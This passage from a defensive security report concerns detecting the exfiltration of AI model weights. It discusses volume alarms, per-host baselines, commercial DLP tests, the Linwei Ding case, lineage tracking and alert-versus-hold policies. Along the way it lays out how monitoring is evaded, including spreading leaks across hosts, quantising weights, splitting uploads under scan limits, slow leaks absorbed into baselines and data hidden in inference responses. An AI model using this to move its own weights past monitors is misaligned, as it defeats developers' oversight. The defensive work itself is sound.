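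A CUSUM can be used without knowing when the leak began. With an allowance of 50 GB and a threshold of 480 GB, it produces a false alarm about every two years, roughly the same rate as the daily alarm, so the two can be compared fairly. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM then has about an 80% chance of catching the leak within the 30 days, and takes 20 days on average. About two thirds of the model would be gone by then, so this alarm is more useful for revealing a theft than for stopping it.

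Monitoring each host separately helps far more than changing the statistic. If the whole leak comes from one host that normally sends 5 GB a day with a standard deviation of 2 GB, the extra 67 GB is about 33 standard deviations. A daily alarm would go off on the first day, after about 3% of the model had left.

That advantage depends on the leak coming from few machines. If it were spread across 100 such hosts, it would add only a third of a standard deviation to each one's traffic. If the hosts are independent, their combined traffic has a standard deviation of 20 GB a day, so the leak would still raise the group's total by 3.3 standard deviations. A defender should therefore keep baselines for single hosts, groups of similar hosts and the whole site.

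A smaller copy is harder to detect in the site's total traffic. The 0.5 TB version in a 4-bit format adds only 17 GB a day, which puts the site's monthly total 0.9 deviations above normal. The single host's daily traffic is still more than eight deviations above normal.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that each day's traffic is independent of the previous day's and that the defender knows the true baseline, but neither is quite true in practice.

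Busy days tend to cluster, for example during a product launch. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each additional day between them, the standard deviation of the 30-day total rises from 548 GB to about 930 GB. The leak then raises the total only 2.2 standard deviations above normal. A CUSUM also produces more false alarms, because harmless excesses arrive in runs and add up. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends remove some of this correlation, but not the part caused by a launch.

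The defender also has to estimate the baseline from past traffic. An estimate based on 30 earlier days has random error, which reduces the leak's distance above the baseline from 3.7 to 2.6 standard deviations even if the days are independent. A longer history reduces this error but is more likely to include a time when the business was smaller. A 7% rise in customer demand would add about as many bytes each day as the leak.

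Large outbound volumes are more common than they would be in a normal distribution. Marchetti and colleagues found that a few hosts in their network uploaded far more than the rest, and concluded that no single threshold works well on such a distribution.

The result for the single host is much more reliable, because 67 GB would still be more than three deviations even if the host's normal variation were ten times as large as the defender believes. Most of the unreliable results above concern the site's total, which is a good reason not to rely on that total alone.

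### Ranking hosts by suspicious uploads

An alternative to fixed thresholds is to rank hosts and have analysts investigate the top of the list. Marchetti and colleagues tested this approach on five months of flow records from their network. Each day's records, about 140 million of them, compressed to 1.7 GB and took under two minutes to analyse. A company can therefore keep a year of records and search them again after an incident.

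Their software counted each host's uploaded megabytes, connections to outside machines and outside addresses. It then combined three measures of suspicion: how far the host was from the average host, how much it had changed from its own median for the previous 14 days, and how unusual the direction of the change was. A host that uploads much more to fewer addresses, for example, has changed in an unusual direction.

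In one test, the researchers added 40 GB to one day's uploads from a host that normally uploaded about 6.4 MB a day. The host ranked first, whereas sorting by bytes alone would have put it third. With 9 GB added, it ranked second instead of seventh.

They repeated the test on 140 days with transfers of different sizes. In the table, the first number is the host's median rank under their method and the second is its median rank when hosts are sorted by bytes.

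| Data added in one day | Typical host | Host at the 95th percentile of uploads | Host at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 117.5 / 323 | 225 / 129.5 | 50 / 38 |
| 500 MB | 17 / 53.5 | 48.5 / 51 | 36.5 / 26.5 |
| 10 GB | 2 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 5 |

The method was clearly better for typical hosts and worse for the heaviest uploaders, whose traffic already varied a lot. These results don't support the paper's claim that the method would always detect a leak of 500 MB a day. The 95th-percentile host had a median rank of 48.5, so an analyst who checked the top 50 would miss it on nearly half the days.

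The results are still encouraging for large models, since the 67 GB a day in the example is more than six times the largest transfer in the table. However, the experiment added each transfer to a single day, so it doesn't show what happens when a leak continues long enough to affect the 14-day median. A daily ranking is also too slow for the 27-minute transfer considered earlier. Colajanni, Guido and Marchetti later proposed monitoring each internal host online instead.

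### Servers that already send heavily

A total byte count doesn't include when the bytes were sent. In *Malicious Overtones*, Powell (2019) examined whether timing could reveal leaks whose size looked normal. He collected two weeks of unsampled flow records from a workstation, an email gateway and a web server at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. His detector analyzed the bytes sent and received over time between each pair of internal and external machines.

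One part of the detector learned the usual balance between incoming and outgoing data. The other parts used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into regular rhythms, to learn when data normally moved. Powell then simulated 2,000 thefts of each of four types, combining regular or irregular timing with constant or varying amounts of data. The table shows how many thefts with normal-looking byte counts the timing parts caught when the detector was set to flag 2% of harmless traffic.

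| Machine | Regular timing, constant amounts | Irregular timing, varying amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 85% | 80% |
| Email gateway | 72% | 45% |
| Web server | about 50% | about 20% |

The workstation mostly received data, so a large upload looked unusual. The web server routinely sent data to unfamiliar hosts, often at regular intervals, so theft looked much like its normal traffic. Powell concluded that even simple leaks are hard to detect on servers of this kind.

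A false-positive rate of 2% is also too high for analysts to use the method across a whole company without another filter or a much stricter setting. The workstation had 4,143 exchanges with outside machines in two weeks, which implies about six false alarms a day. A company with 10,000 similar workstations would have nearly 60,000 a day.

Powell recommends watching the traffic from a company's own data stores to any server that sends out a lot of data. In his test, a detector could recognise files of 25 MB to 1.5 GB being copied to the web server without flagging any of about 12,000 ordinary internal exchanges. He tried only five files on one server, but the approach suits weights well because an intruder may have to gather many large shards before sending them out.

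Byte counts also proved useful in a more recent study of I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) trained a classifier to separate theft from legitimate I2P traffic. The classifier detected 92.85% of the thefts with an overall accuracy of 91.11%, and statistics about the bytes transferred contributed most to its decisions. If half the test cases were thefts, those figures imply that it flagged about 11% of the legitimate ones. That rate would be far too high for ordinary web traffic, and a model developer could more easily block I2P altogether.

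### Training clusters and inference servers

Training clusters and inference servers hold the same weights but need different baselines. A training cluster moves a lot of data between its own machines but may send very little outside the cluster. It downloads datasets and software, saves checkpoints to internal storage, and sends small progress updates. An outbound transfer of tens of gigabytes should therefore be obvious. If the cluster has no legitimate reason to send that much, a hard byte limit may be simpler than a statistical alarm.

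Checkpoints complicate this baseline because a developer may copy them to another region or to a cloud partner, 2 TB at a time. The monitoring system should treat transfers to those destinations separately and compare each one with the schedule of saved checkpoints. It should raise an alert for any copy that no training job requested, even if the size is normal.

Like Powell's web server, an inference server exists to send data out, and the amount varies with customer demand. The monitor can remove much of that variation by using the gateway's log of requests and responses. It calculates how many bytes the logged responses should have taken, subtracts that from what the server actually sent, and builds a baseline for the remainder.

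In the 1 TB example, using the log to account for demand might reduce the unexplained daily variation from 100 GB to 10 GB, a figure invented for illustration. A separate transfer of 67 GB a day would then stand out by 6.7 standard deviations instead of 0.67. The method fails if the intruder can alter the log.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recommend that the gateway release only responses to logged requests, which would make the baseline for unrequested messages zero. Volume monitoring would still miss data hidden in the wording of ordinary responses, because it adds no bytes, so those responses still need a replay check.

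### Backups, releases and faulty machines

Backups are the most predictable source of false alarms. A weekly full backup may be many times larger than the daily backups. A baseline for Sunday at 2 a.m. can account for this, but it needs several weeks of history because each week adds only one Sunday.

Model releases are rarer and larger. Publishing the 2 TB model in one day puts the example site 20 deviations above normal. Customer migrations and large dataset deliveries have a similar effect. Past traffic will not predict these events, but somebody at the company usually knows about them in advance.

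A defender can ask staff to register such transfers with the expected source, destination, time and size. The monitoring software should subtract the expected bytes and examine the rest. If it instead ignores all traffic to that destination, a 200 GB backup that grows to 267 GB raises no alarm. The registered size should come from the backup software or the file list, because an insider registering a transfer could overstate its size.

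Faulty machines also produce unusual traffic. *The Potential of Erroneous Outbound Traffic Analysis to Unveil Silent Internal Anomalies* (2026) describes three months of outbound packets, collected on a university campus, that showed signs of an error. There were about 300,000 an hour, only 0.06% of the outbound rate. Some came from misconfigured computers that kept trying to reach inactive names. Such errors add too little traffic to trigger an alarm on total bytes, but they could distort baselines that count connections or destinations.

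Unusual patterns aren't always harmless. One host on the campus repeatedly contacted the same outside address, and the researchers traced this to LockBit, a family of ransomware. An analyst who finds an unusual pattern should therefore look for its cause before adding an exception.

### Baselines that absorb a leak

A baseline has to change as the business grows, but if it updates automatically from recent traffic, a slow leak will also become part of it. The risk depends on how quickly the baseline updates.

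*Cumulative Sum Algorithm for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (2012) describes a common way to handle changing traffic, which is to subtract a moving average from each new count before adding the difference to a CUSUM. This suits the attacks in that paper, which flood a server with a large, sudden burst of connection requests, but it works badly for a steady leak.

Suppose each day's traffic contributes a tenth of the new moving average. When the 67 GB-a-day leak begins, the apparent excess over that average is 67 GB on the first day, 60 on the second, 54 on the third and 49 on the fourth. After the CUSUM subtracts its 50 GB daily allowance, the first three days add about 31 GB in total, far below the 480 GB threshold. From the fourth day, the excess is smaller than the allowance, so the leak can continue for the rest of the month without raising the sum.

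The 14-day median that Marchetti and colleagues use stays near the host's normal volume for longer, then changes abruptly. Once a leak has lasted eight days, it covers more than half the window, and the host no longer appears to have changed. Their comparison with other hosts still helps, because 67 GB a day is unusual for an office computer however long it continues.

A safer design keeps a second baseline that ends well before the current period. If it uses only traffic from more than 60 days ago, a 30-day leak cannot affect it while the leak is under way. But ordinary growth then looks like excess traffic. At 3% growth a month, the example site would send about 60 GB a day more after two months, nearly as much as the leak adds. For inference servers, comparing bytes sent with the number of logged responses avoids most of this problem.

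For other machines, somebody should approve any lasting rise in the baseline and record the reason. The approver needs to know which hosts, accounts and destinations caused the increase. Sales growth would explain a rise spread across thousands of customers. But if a single storage account receives an extra 67 GB every day, the defender should find out what the files are before accepting the new level as normal.

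## How commercial data loss prevention tools have performed

Most companies buy DLP software instead of writing their own, so their chances of detecting outgoing weights depend on what the product can do. Public evidence about this is limited. Independent researchers tested two products in 2009 and three in 2015. Companies that sell simulated attacks publish yearly statistics about their customers, and court documents describe how a Google engineer took AI trade secrets. No public test of a commercial product seems to have used a file of model weights, so buyers have to infer how a product would handle weights from how it handled documents.

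### Independent tests in 2009 and 2015

The earliest of these tests comes from the German security firm ERNW. *Data Leakage Prevention* (Luft, 2009) examined McAfee Host Data Loss Prevention and the Websense Data Security Suite for a customer that wanted its staff to use USB sticks without copying sensitive files to them, so most of the work concerned removable drives rather than network traffic. Luft was sceptical from the start and listed "potential snake oil" among his motives in *Can Data Leakage Prevention Prevent Data Leakage?*, his slides for a talk.

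He gave both products a rule to block any file containing the word SECRET. Both blocked a plain text file, but they missed the word when they couldn't identify the file's type and when it appeared in an image's metadata. The McAfee product also monitored only part of a USB hard drive, and when it deleted a forbidden file from a disk, the contents could still be recovered.

The Websense product froze the whole computer every time Luft copied a 5 GB file to a USB stick. With the agent switched off, the copy went through normally. The file was the size of one weight shard in the earlier example, which is as close as any of these tests came to a model. Luft suspected a programming error, and a fault in software from 2009 is very weak evidence about a product on sale today. But it illustrates a continuing risk, because people whose computers freeze will ask for an exemption for large files.

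He also found that someone on the local network could intercept the reports that the agent sent to its central server, including copies of the blocked files. He attributes this flaw to Websense in his detailed findings but to McAfee in his summary. A company that protects weights should check whether its DLP system keeps copies of the files it blocks. If it does, the incident archive may accumulate shards of the weights and will need the same protection as the model.

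Luft concluded that the products were immature and could not even be relied on to prevent accidents. A group of Swiss researchers got somewhat better results in 2015, when they tested three endpoint agents from major vendors, which they left anonymous. They looked only at web traffic. Their three rules covered email addresses and two secret keywords, and their seven file types were plain text, Word, Excel, PDF and three kinds of compressed text file. The results depended mostly on who was sending the data:

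| Sender | What the three products did |
|---|---|
| Employee using a browser normally | All three stopped most ordinary file uploads; two also stopped pasted text |
| Insider deliberately disguising data in a browser | Each stopped some attempts, but none was reliable |
| Malware or an intruder in full control of the computer | None was reliable, though two stopped files that nobody had disguised |

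Even with ordinary uploads, one product could not handle one of the compressed formats, and another failed to enforce one of the keyword rules on Word and Excel files.

The researchers traced many of the failures to where each product inspected data. Two products monitored the clipboard and network traffic, while the third monitored files the browser opened. Anything the browser did to a file afterwards didn't affect the third product, but it didn't check pasted text or files sent by other programs. The researchers argued that to stop an insider who has only a browser, a product needs to check both files and pasted text before the browser can alter them. They found no combination that would stop an intruder with full control of the computer, although a network gateway would still record the connections for later investigation.

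Some of these products had received high marks in trade magazines. One vendor stated outright that its product protected against insiders and malware, but the tests contradicted this. Only one of the three vendors was open about the limitation. *Data Leakage Prevention* (Hauer, 2014), a position paper rather than a test, had similarly argued that products used as delivered could not reliably protect information and could at best make some incidents less likely.

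There seems to be no later independent test of this kind. This is a serious gap, because since 2015 vendors have added machine-learning detectors and companies have moved much of their data to cloud storage. The products handled accidental leaks best, but the tests provide little evidence about accidental uploads of weights. Every rule looked for text, and a weight shard contains very little of it, so all three products would probably have missed an engineer accidentally uploading one in 2015.

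### Large files and files the software cannot open

A product's manual is more useful than a test for some questions, because it should state the largest file the software scans and what happens to larger ones. The limit may differ between a vendor's endpoint agent and its cloud service, and an update may change it. Buyers therefore need the limit for the version and inspection point they will use.

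Suppose the limit is 100 MB, a figure chosen for illustration. A 5 GB shard is 50 times as large, and how much the product can learn about it depends on what it does above the limit:

| Treatment of files above 100 MB | What happens to a 5 GB shard |
|---|---|
| Let through without scanning | The software has only the name, size, sender and destination |
| Scan the first 100 MB | It can read the header and 2% of the file |
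| Block | The shard stays inside, along with every other large file |
| Scan in full despite the limit, on a separate server | Every check is possible, but the transfer has to wait |

Scanning the first 2% of a file is enough for every check except a whole-file hash. The header is at the front, the alternate-byte test needs only 4 KB, and the first 100 MB contains about 1,500 content-defined chunks, far more than the software needs to recognise a registered shard. But the product must be able to run these checks, and one that only extracts text would gain little from reading more of the file.

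With a limit of 100 MB, the product would skip nearly every complete model. Even the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, takes up 397 MB. The product would still inspect adapters, which are small additions to a model, since those in the Hugging Face sample averaged about 52 MB.

The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to the file or to each web request. If an upload tool sends the shard in 8 MB parts, no single request comes near 100 MB. The product may then log hundreds of successful scans without recognising the model. A buyer should ask the vendor whether the product reassembles the parts before applying the limit.

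Files of an unfamiliar type cause a similar problem. A text-based product usually converts a file to text and then applies its rules. If it can't read the format, the conversion may produce no text, so the rules have nothing to match and the product reports the file as clean. This may be why, in 2009, both products missed a keyword in a file they couldn't identify, although Luft could test only their behaviour, not their code.

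A useful log therefore needs to distinguish files that the software read completely from those it read partly or not at all. Without this distinction, the largest files will tend to look the safest, and the company cannot calculate what share of outbound bytes its software has read.

A product often has more than one setting for whether it fails open or closed. It may have separate rules for encrypted archives, oversized files, damaged files and scans that time out. At 100 MB per second, scanning a 5 GB shard takes 50 seconds. If the product stops after 30 seconds, it has read only 3 GB and must still block the file or let it through. A company may believe that its product fails closed because it blocks encrypted archives, while the same product lets through any file whose scan times out. For weights, the time limit may matter more than the handling of encrypted archives, because an accidental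 upload is more likely to be a huge unencrypted file than an encrypted one.

### Simulated attacks

More recent figures come from attack simulation. A company runs software that performs harmless versions of an attacker's actions on its own network, such as collecting passwords or sending data outside. The software then checks whether the company's defences blocked each action, recorded it or raised an alert. Unlike laboratory tests, these simulations measure working systems, with all their exceptions and mistakes.

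The most quoted figures come from Picus Security, which sells attack simulations. Picus Security (2025) reported that its customers' defences stopped only 3% of simulated attempts to send data out, down from 9% in 2024. Across all types of attack, the defences stopped 62%, down from 69%. The report was based on more than 160 million simulations of all types. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that data exfiltration was the least prevented type of attack for the third year in a row.

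The overall rate recovered to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026), which draws on more than 338 million simulations. The findings Picus highlighted concern other stages of an attack, so they don't show whether the 3% figure improved. Picus separately used automated software to act as an intruder already inside the network, and the defences blocked 37% of its actions. They blocked only about one in ten quiet actions, such as mapping the network and finding shared files. A thief would need to take similar steps to find the weights.

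A DLP rule that misses one shard of the 2 TB model will probably miss the other 399 for the same reason, so the 3% figure does not give an independent chance of stopping each shard. If it did, the product would block about 12 of the 400 shards and would almost certainly raise an alert during the theft.

Picus's own data illustrate this dependence. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) describes a password-stealing tool that defences blocked 94% of the time when it used its best-known method and 3% of the time when it used another, so an average would misrepresent both cases. Similarly, a product might recognise nearly every safetensors file by its header but almost no fragments from the middle of one, and its average detection rate would depend on how many of each the tester sent.

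The decline from 9% to 3% may also be less meaningful than it looks. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* points out that the simulations run in the networks of Picus's customers. Both the customers and the attacks can change from year to year. In 2026, the prevention score for education fell by 30 points to 40%, while the score for transportation rose by 29 points to 79%. Picus interprets such swings as evidence that good security needs constant upkeep. That may be partly true, but whole industries seem unlikely to have improved or deteriorated so much in a year, and a change in which customers ran the tests could produce the same swings.

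SafeBreach, a competing simulation vendor, reports a very different figure. It analysed more than 1.8 million simulations that its customers ran in 2025 and found that DLP controls blocked about 70% of the threats they faced. Network inspection blocked about 65% and endpoint controls about 53%.

These figures could both be accurate, because Picus counted how many exfiltration attempts any defence stopped, while SafeBreach counted how many threats each kind of control blocked. Customers without DLP software could lower Picus's figure but would presumably be missing from SafeBreach's. Each company also chooses its own attacks. DLP can look nearly useless or fairly good depending on whether only the 3% or only the 70% is quoted, and neither figure was measured on model weights.

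Both companies sell simulations, so they have a reason to publish worrying results. Picus's main recommendation in 2026 was that organisations should test their defences continuously, which is the service it sells. The measurements may still be accurate, but no outside group appears to have checked them.

The figures on alerts may be more useful to a model developer than the prevention rates. In 2026, Picus's customers recorded 58% of the simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. If every alert came from a recorded attack, about three quarters of the recorded attacks produced no alert. Performance problems made up 49% of the faults Picus found in detection rules, up from 24% a year earlier. Rules that already perform poorly on ordinary logs would probably perform worse on files of several gigabytes.

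### The Linwei Ding case

Google did not notice a theft of confidential files for more than a year, although it had records of it. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on the systems that run Google's AI data centres, uploaded the files to his personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. During that time he was also discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company.

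The former Google engineer took documents, not model weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the evidence at trial covered more than two thousand pages about Google's chips, the software that connects the chips, and Google's networking hardware. The department's *Indictment* (2024) cited more than 500 files, and its *Superseding Indictment* (2025), eleven months later, cited more than 1,000.

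Google had a DLP system at the time that, according to the superseding indictment, "monitored and logged certain data transfers". Google also logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Prosecutors alleged that the way Ding prepared the files helped him avoid immediate detection. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Justice Department's stronger allegation that he evaded the DLP system.

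It isn't clear how badly the product itself failed. The indictment does not state whether Google had set the system to block such uploads, raise an alert or only keep a record. Prosecutors also had a reason to describe Google's security favourably, because information counts as a trade secret under US law only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the trade-secret convictions. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced on 1 September to one day short of 12 months in prison,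 and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling but described it as systematic and brazen at the sentencing. The first description is more worrying for a security team because it suggests that avoiding detection for a year did not take much skill.

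Ding's case is a poor guide to how a theft of weights would look on the network. If his 1,000 files averaged 1 MB, they came to about 1 GB over 346 days, or roughly 3 MB a day. That is less than half the 6.4 MB that a typical host uploaded daily in the network Marchetti and colleagues studied. Sending the 2 TB model over the same period would take about 5.8 GB a day, some 900 times the typical host's uploads. Volume monitoring would have had little chance of detecting Ding, but it would have a good chance of detecting someone sending weights from an office computer. Rules that search for text would be better at detecting theft like Ding's than the theft of weights.

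### The upload that Google detected

Google did detect one of Ding's uploads within six days. He uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China, and an investigator questioned him on 8 December.

Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential information he held, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google seems to have accepted this. According to the Justice Department, he copied the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after the interview.

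On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. The first was by then about 19 months old. In neither this case nor Equifax's is a rule that recognised the stolen data known to have revealed the theft.

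The detection in December is the best public example of monitoring that exposed a theft from an AI developer, although nobody has said which system caught it. It could have been the DLP software, the transfer logs, or Google's automated checks of employees' login locations, so the detection can't be credited to any particular kind of product.

Google's response to the alert probably mattered more than the alert itself. The logs already recorded the earlier uploads, and searching them on 8 December would have turned up evidence that contradicted Ding's story while he still worked there. A developer that receives an alert on one shard should therefore immediately search for other transfers by the same person, going back at least a year.

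Public cases probably understate how well DLP works. Failures lead to indictments and official reports, but when software blocks an accidental upload, the company has nothing to report to a court or regulator, and when an insider gives up after a warning, there may be no investigation. Public cases also leave out thefts that no one has noticed, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than they suggest.

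### Tracking where a file came from

Some vendors argue that products should follow a file's history instead of examining its contents. Cyberhaven, which sells this kind of software under the name data lineage, presents it as a way for AI companies to protect their models. The idea suits weights rather well, because the software doesn't need to understand the file at all. For an engineer's laptop with an agent installed, it could work like this:

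1. The company marks the storage folder that holds its secret model as restricted.
2. The engineer downloads a shard, and the agent records that the new file came from that folder.
3. The engineer converts the shard to a 4-bit format. The agent sees a program read the restricted file and write another, so it marks the new file as restricted too.
4. The engineer puts the result in an encrypted archive, and the mark passes to the archive in the same way.
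5. The browser opens the archive to upload it to a personal account. The agent compares the file's origin with the destination and blocks the upload.

A fingerprint of the original shard would fail at step 3, and inspection at a proxy would fail at step 4. The file's size makes no difference either, because the agent records only which programs read and wrote the file. The 2015 tests give this approach some independent support, since the product that checked files as the browser opened them was unaffected by what the browser did next. But that product still examined the files' contents, so the tests support only the choice to monitor files as programs open them.

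The record breaks wherever a file passes through a machine the software doesn't cover. If the engineer converts the shard on a training server without an agent and then copies the result to the laptop, the laptop's agent records it as a new file from an internal server. Like other endpoint agents, lineage software cannot follow copies between cloud accounts without the provider's logs, and an intruder may be able to tamper with it.

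Lineage can also mark files that contain no weights. A program that tests a model reads the weights and writes its scores to a spreadsheet, which is then restricted under the rule in step 3. If the program writes 200 such files a day, the engineer may soon be unable to send anyone the results. The vendor has to decide when a mark should lapse, for instance when the new file is a tiny fraction of the original's size, and every such exception lets some data through unmarked.

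The problem is worst on an inference server, where every response comes from a program that has read the weights. Depending on how strict it is, a lineage tool would restrict either every response or none. Lineage therefore cannot find data hidden in responses and cannot replace a replay check.

A well-configured lineage tool would probably have raised an alert about Ding, because his files came from restricted sources and went to a personal account, which is the pattern these tools look for. But Google already logged transfers to outside storage services, and the logs did not help until someone searched them. No independent test seems to have compared lineage with content inspection, on documents or on weights, so the claim that lineage works better is supported only by vendors' statements and the reasoning behind the design.

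That logic is strongest for a company whose secret weights sit in a few known folders and whose engineers use managed laptops. Such a company could start with a rule that covers only large files from those folders going to any outside account. The rule would miss the spreadsheets and most small files, but there are very few innocent reasons to send out a 5 GB file that came from those folders. Before paying for more, the company should ask the vendor to track one of the company's own weight shards through a download, a conversion and an attempted upload, and to show what the log contains at each step.

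## Setting alarms, responding and testing the system

An alert about an outgoing shard is useful only if someone reads it in time and can stop the transfer. An increase in false alerts makes this harder.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company sends out 10 million objects a day, counting each file or web request as one object, and on one particular day a single object is a stolen shard. A detector that always recognises weights but has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise

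10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

false alerts alongside the true one. If each alert took ten minutes to check, a day's alerts would occupy about 200 analysts. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 10 million.

This result surprises people because they tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

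He then considered a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector found every intrusion, and 58% if it found only 70% of them. With a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector found every intrusion. Reducing false positives therefore matters much more than finding the last few intrusions.

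Axelsson chose these frequencies and called them subjective. He also found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. This may not hold for a security analyst who knows that missing a single alert could let someone steal the company's model, but the finding is still a good reason to keep the number of alerts small.

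### Alerting on fewer transfers

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to limit which objects can trigger them. If only 2,000 of the 10 million objects are large transfers to unapproved destinations, limiting alerts to those transfers means the same detector produces about two false alerts a day, which one analyst can investigate properly.

If a theft happens once in five years, the analyst will still see about 3,650 false alerts for each true one. But someone can now examine every alert, which was impossible at 10,000 a day.

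The estimate of two alerts also assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, which may be optimistic. Large transfers are more likely than ordinary web requests to contain embeddings or scientific arrays. If 5% of the 2,000 transfers were embeddings and the detector flagged them all, it would raise 100 false alerts a day. A developer should therefore measure the rate on the restricted traffic itself. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that false positives should be analyzed as closely as true ones. That analysis could quickly prove useful here, because a single embedding job might cause most of the alerts.

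The restriction also misses some thefts. An adapter may be too small to count as a large transfer, and an upload tool may split a shard into parts that each fall below the size limit. The software should therefore add up each account's transfers to a destination over several days before applying the limit. A backup account that an intruder has taken over would still count as approved. The restriction doesn't work for model responses, which go to users all over the world, so no list of approved destinations can exist for them.

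A developer can recover part of this loss by running the detector on all traffic but only logging the results for traffic outside the restricted group. Nobody reads 10,000 log entries a day, but an investigator who already suspects an account can search them.

### Why error rates do not multiply

Another way to reduce false alerts is to require two detectors to agree. If each flags 0.1% of harmless objects, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect one false alert per million objects, or ten a day. But the correct formula is

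P(both flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

and the last term may be far above 0.1%. Suppose the detectors are the alternate-byte test and a classifier trained on weight files. Embeddings look like weights to both. If the classifier also flags half of the harmless files that the byte test flags, the pair produces 5,000 false alerts a day instead of ten.

Detectors can also miss the same thefts. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of thefts and the system raises an alert if either one flags a file. If the misses were independent, only 1% of thefts would escape both. But if 8% of thefts involve an encrypted file that neither detector can read, at least 8% will escape both, and a third detector that reads file contents would miss those thefts too.

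Detectors that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, a record that an account has just downloaded 400 shards from the model store complements a content test well. An embedding job has no reason to download the shards, and encrypting them afterwards does not erase the record. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, applies similar reasoning to encryption devices. It requires two devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the connection. It also reproduces a NIST warning that such diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

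The developer can measure how often two detectors raise the same false alarms by running both on the same month of harmless traffic and counting the objects that both flag. It is harder to measure how often they miss the same thefts because there are so few real thefts, which is one reason to stage artificial ones.

### Holding a transfer or only raising an alert

The time between the start of a transfer and someone stopping it determines how much of the 2 TB model the thief gets:

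| Time before someone stops the transfer | Sent at 1 Gbit/s | Sent at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.5 GB | 5 GB (one shard) |
| 5 minutes | 38 GB | 375 GB |
| 15 minutes | 113 GB | 1,125 GB |
| 27 minutes | 200 GB | The whole model |

If an analyst responds within 15 minutes, which is fast by most standards, more than half the model will already have been transferred over the faster link. The 0.5 TB 4-bit version would finish transferring in under seven minutes. An alert alone is therefore too slow, so the proxy has to hold a suspicious file automatically until someone decides what to do with it.

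Whether holding is worth the disruption depends on the number of false alerts. Suppose a false hold costs $200 in delay and staff time, and the weights are worth roughly the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Holding is then worthwhile if at least one alert in 390,000 is real. With two false alerts a day and a theft every five years, about one in 3,650 is real, so holding is easily worthwhile. With 10,000 false alerts a day, only about one in 18 million would be real, and the company would spend over $3.6 billion on false holds for each theft it prevented.

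*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for intrusion alarms in general. Acting on every signal wastes effort because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative. Waiting is dangerous when weights may be leaving over a fast link, which can carry up to 75 GB a minute, but the developer can reduce the danger by slowing the transfer. At 10 megabits per second, a suspicious upload sends only 4.5 GB an hour and would need more than 18 days to send the 2 TB model. Slowing also lets a harmless backup continue, so it suits weak evidence such as an unusual volume of traffic.

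A reasonable policy might match the response to the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of a secret model, unapproved destination | Block the transfer and call the analyst on duty |
| Weight header or byte pattern, no match with a public model | Hold the file until someone reviews it |
| Unusual volume, contents unknown | Slow the connection and raise an alert |
| Copy of a restricted folder to an unfamiliar cloud account | Suspend the account's access and raise an alert |

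The proxy cannot pause a copy between cloud accounts, and the copy may finish before the provider's log arrives. Blocking these copies by default and granting exceptions one at a time is safer.

A held file also needs someone with authority to release it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, advises designers to consider requiring several authorised parties to consent before a highly critical operation, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can cause irreversible damage. For weights, the two approvers could be an engineer who knows what the file is and a member of the security team, and neither should be the sender.

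The release should cover one file, identified by its hash, and one destination account, and it should expire after a few hours. Otherwise an approval for a small dataset could later let through a shard of the model weights. If nobody answers at night, the file should stay where it is. A company that cannot accept such delays needs an approver on duty around the clock.

### How long OpenAI took to notice outbound activity

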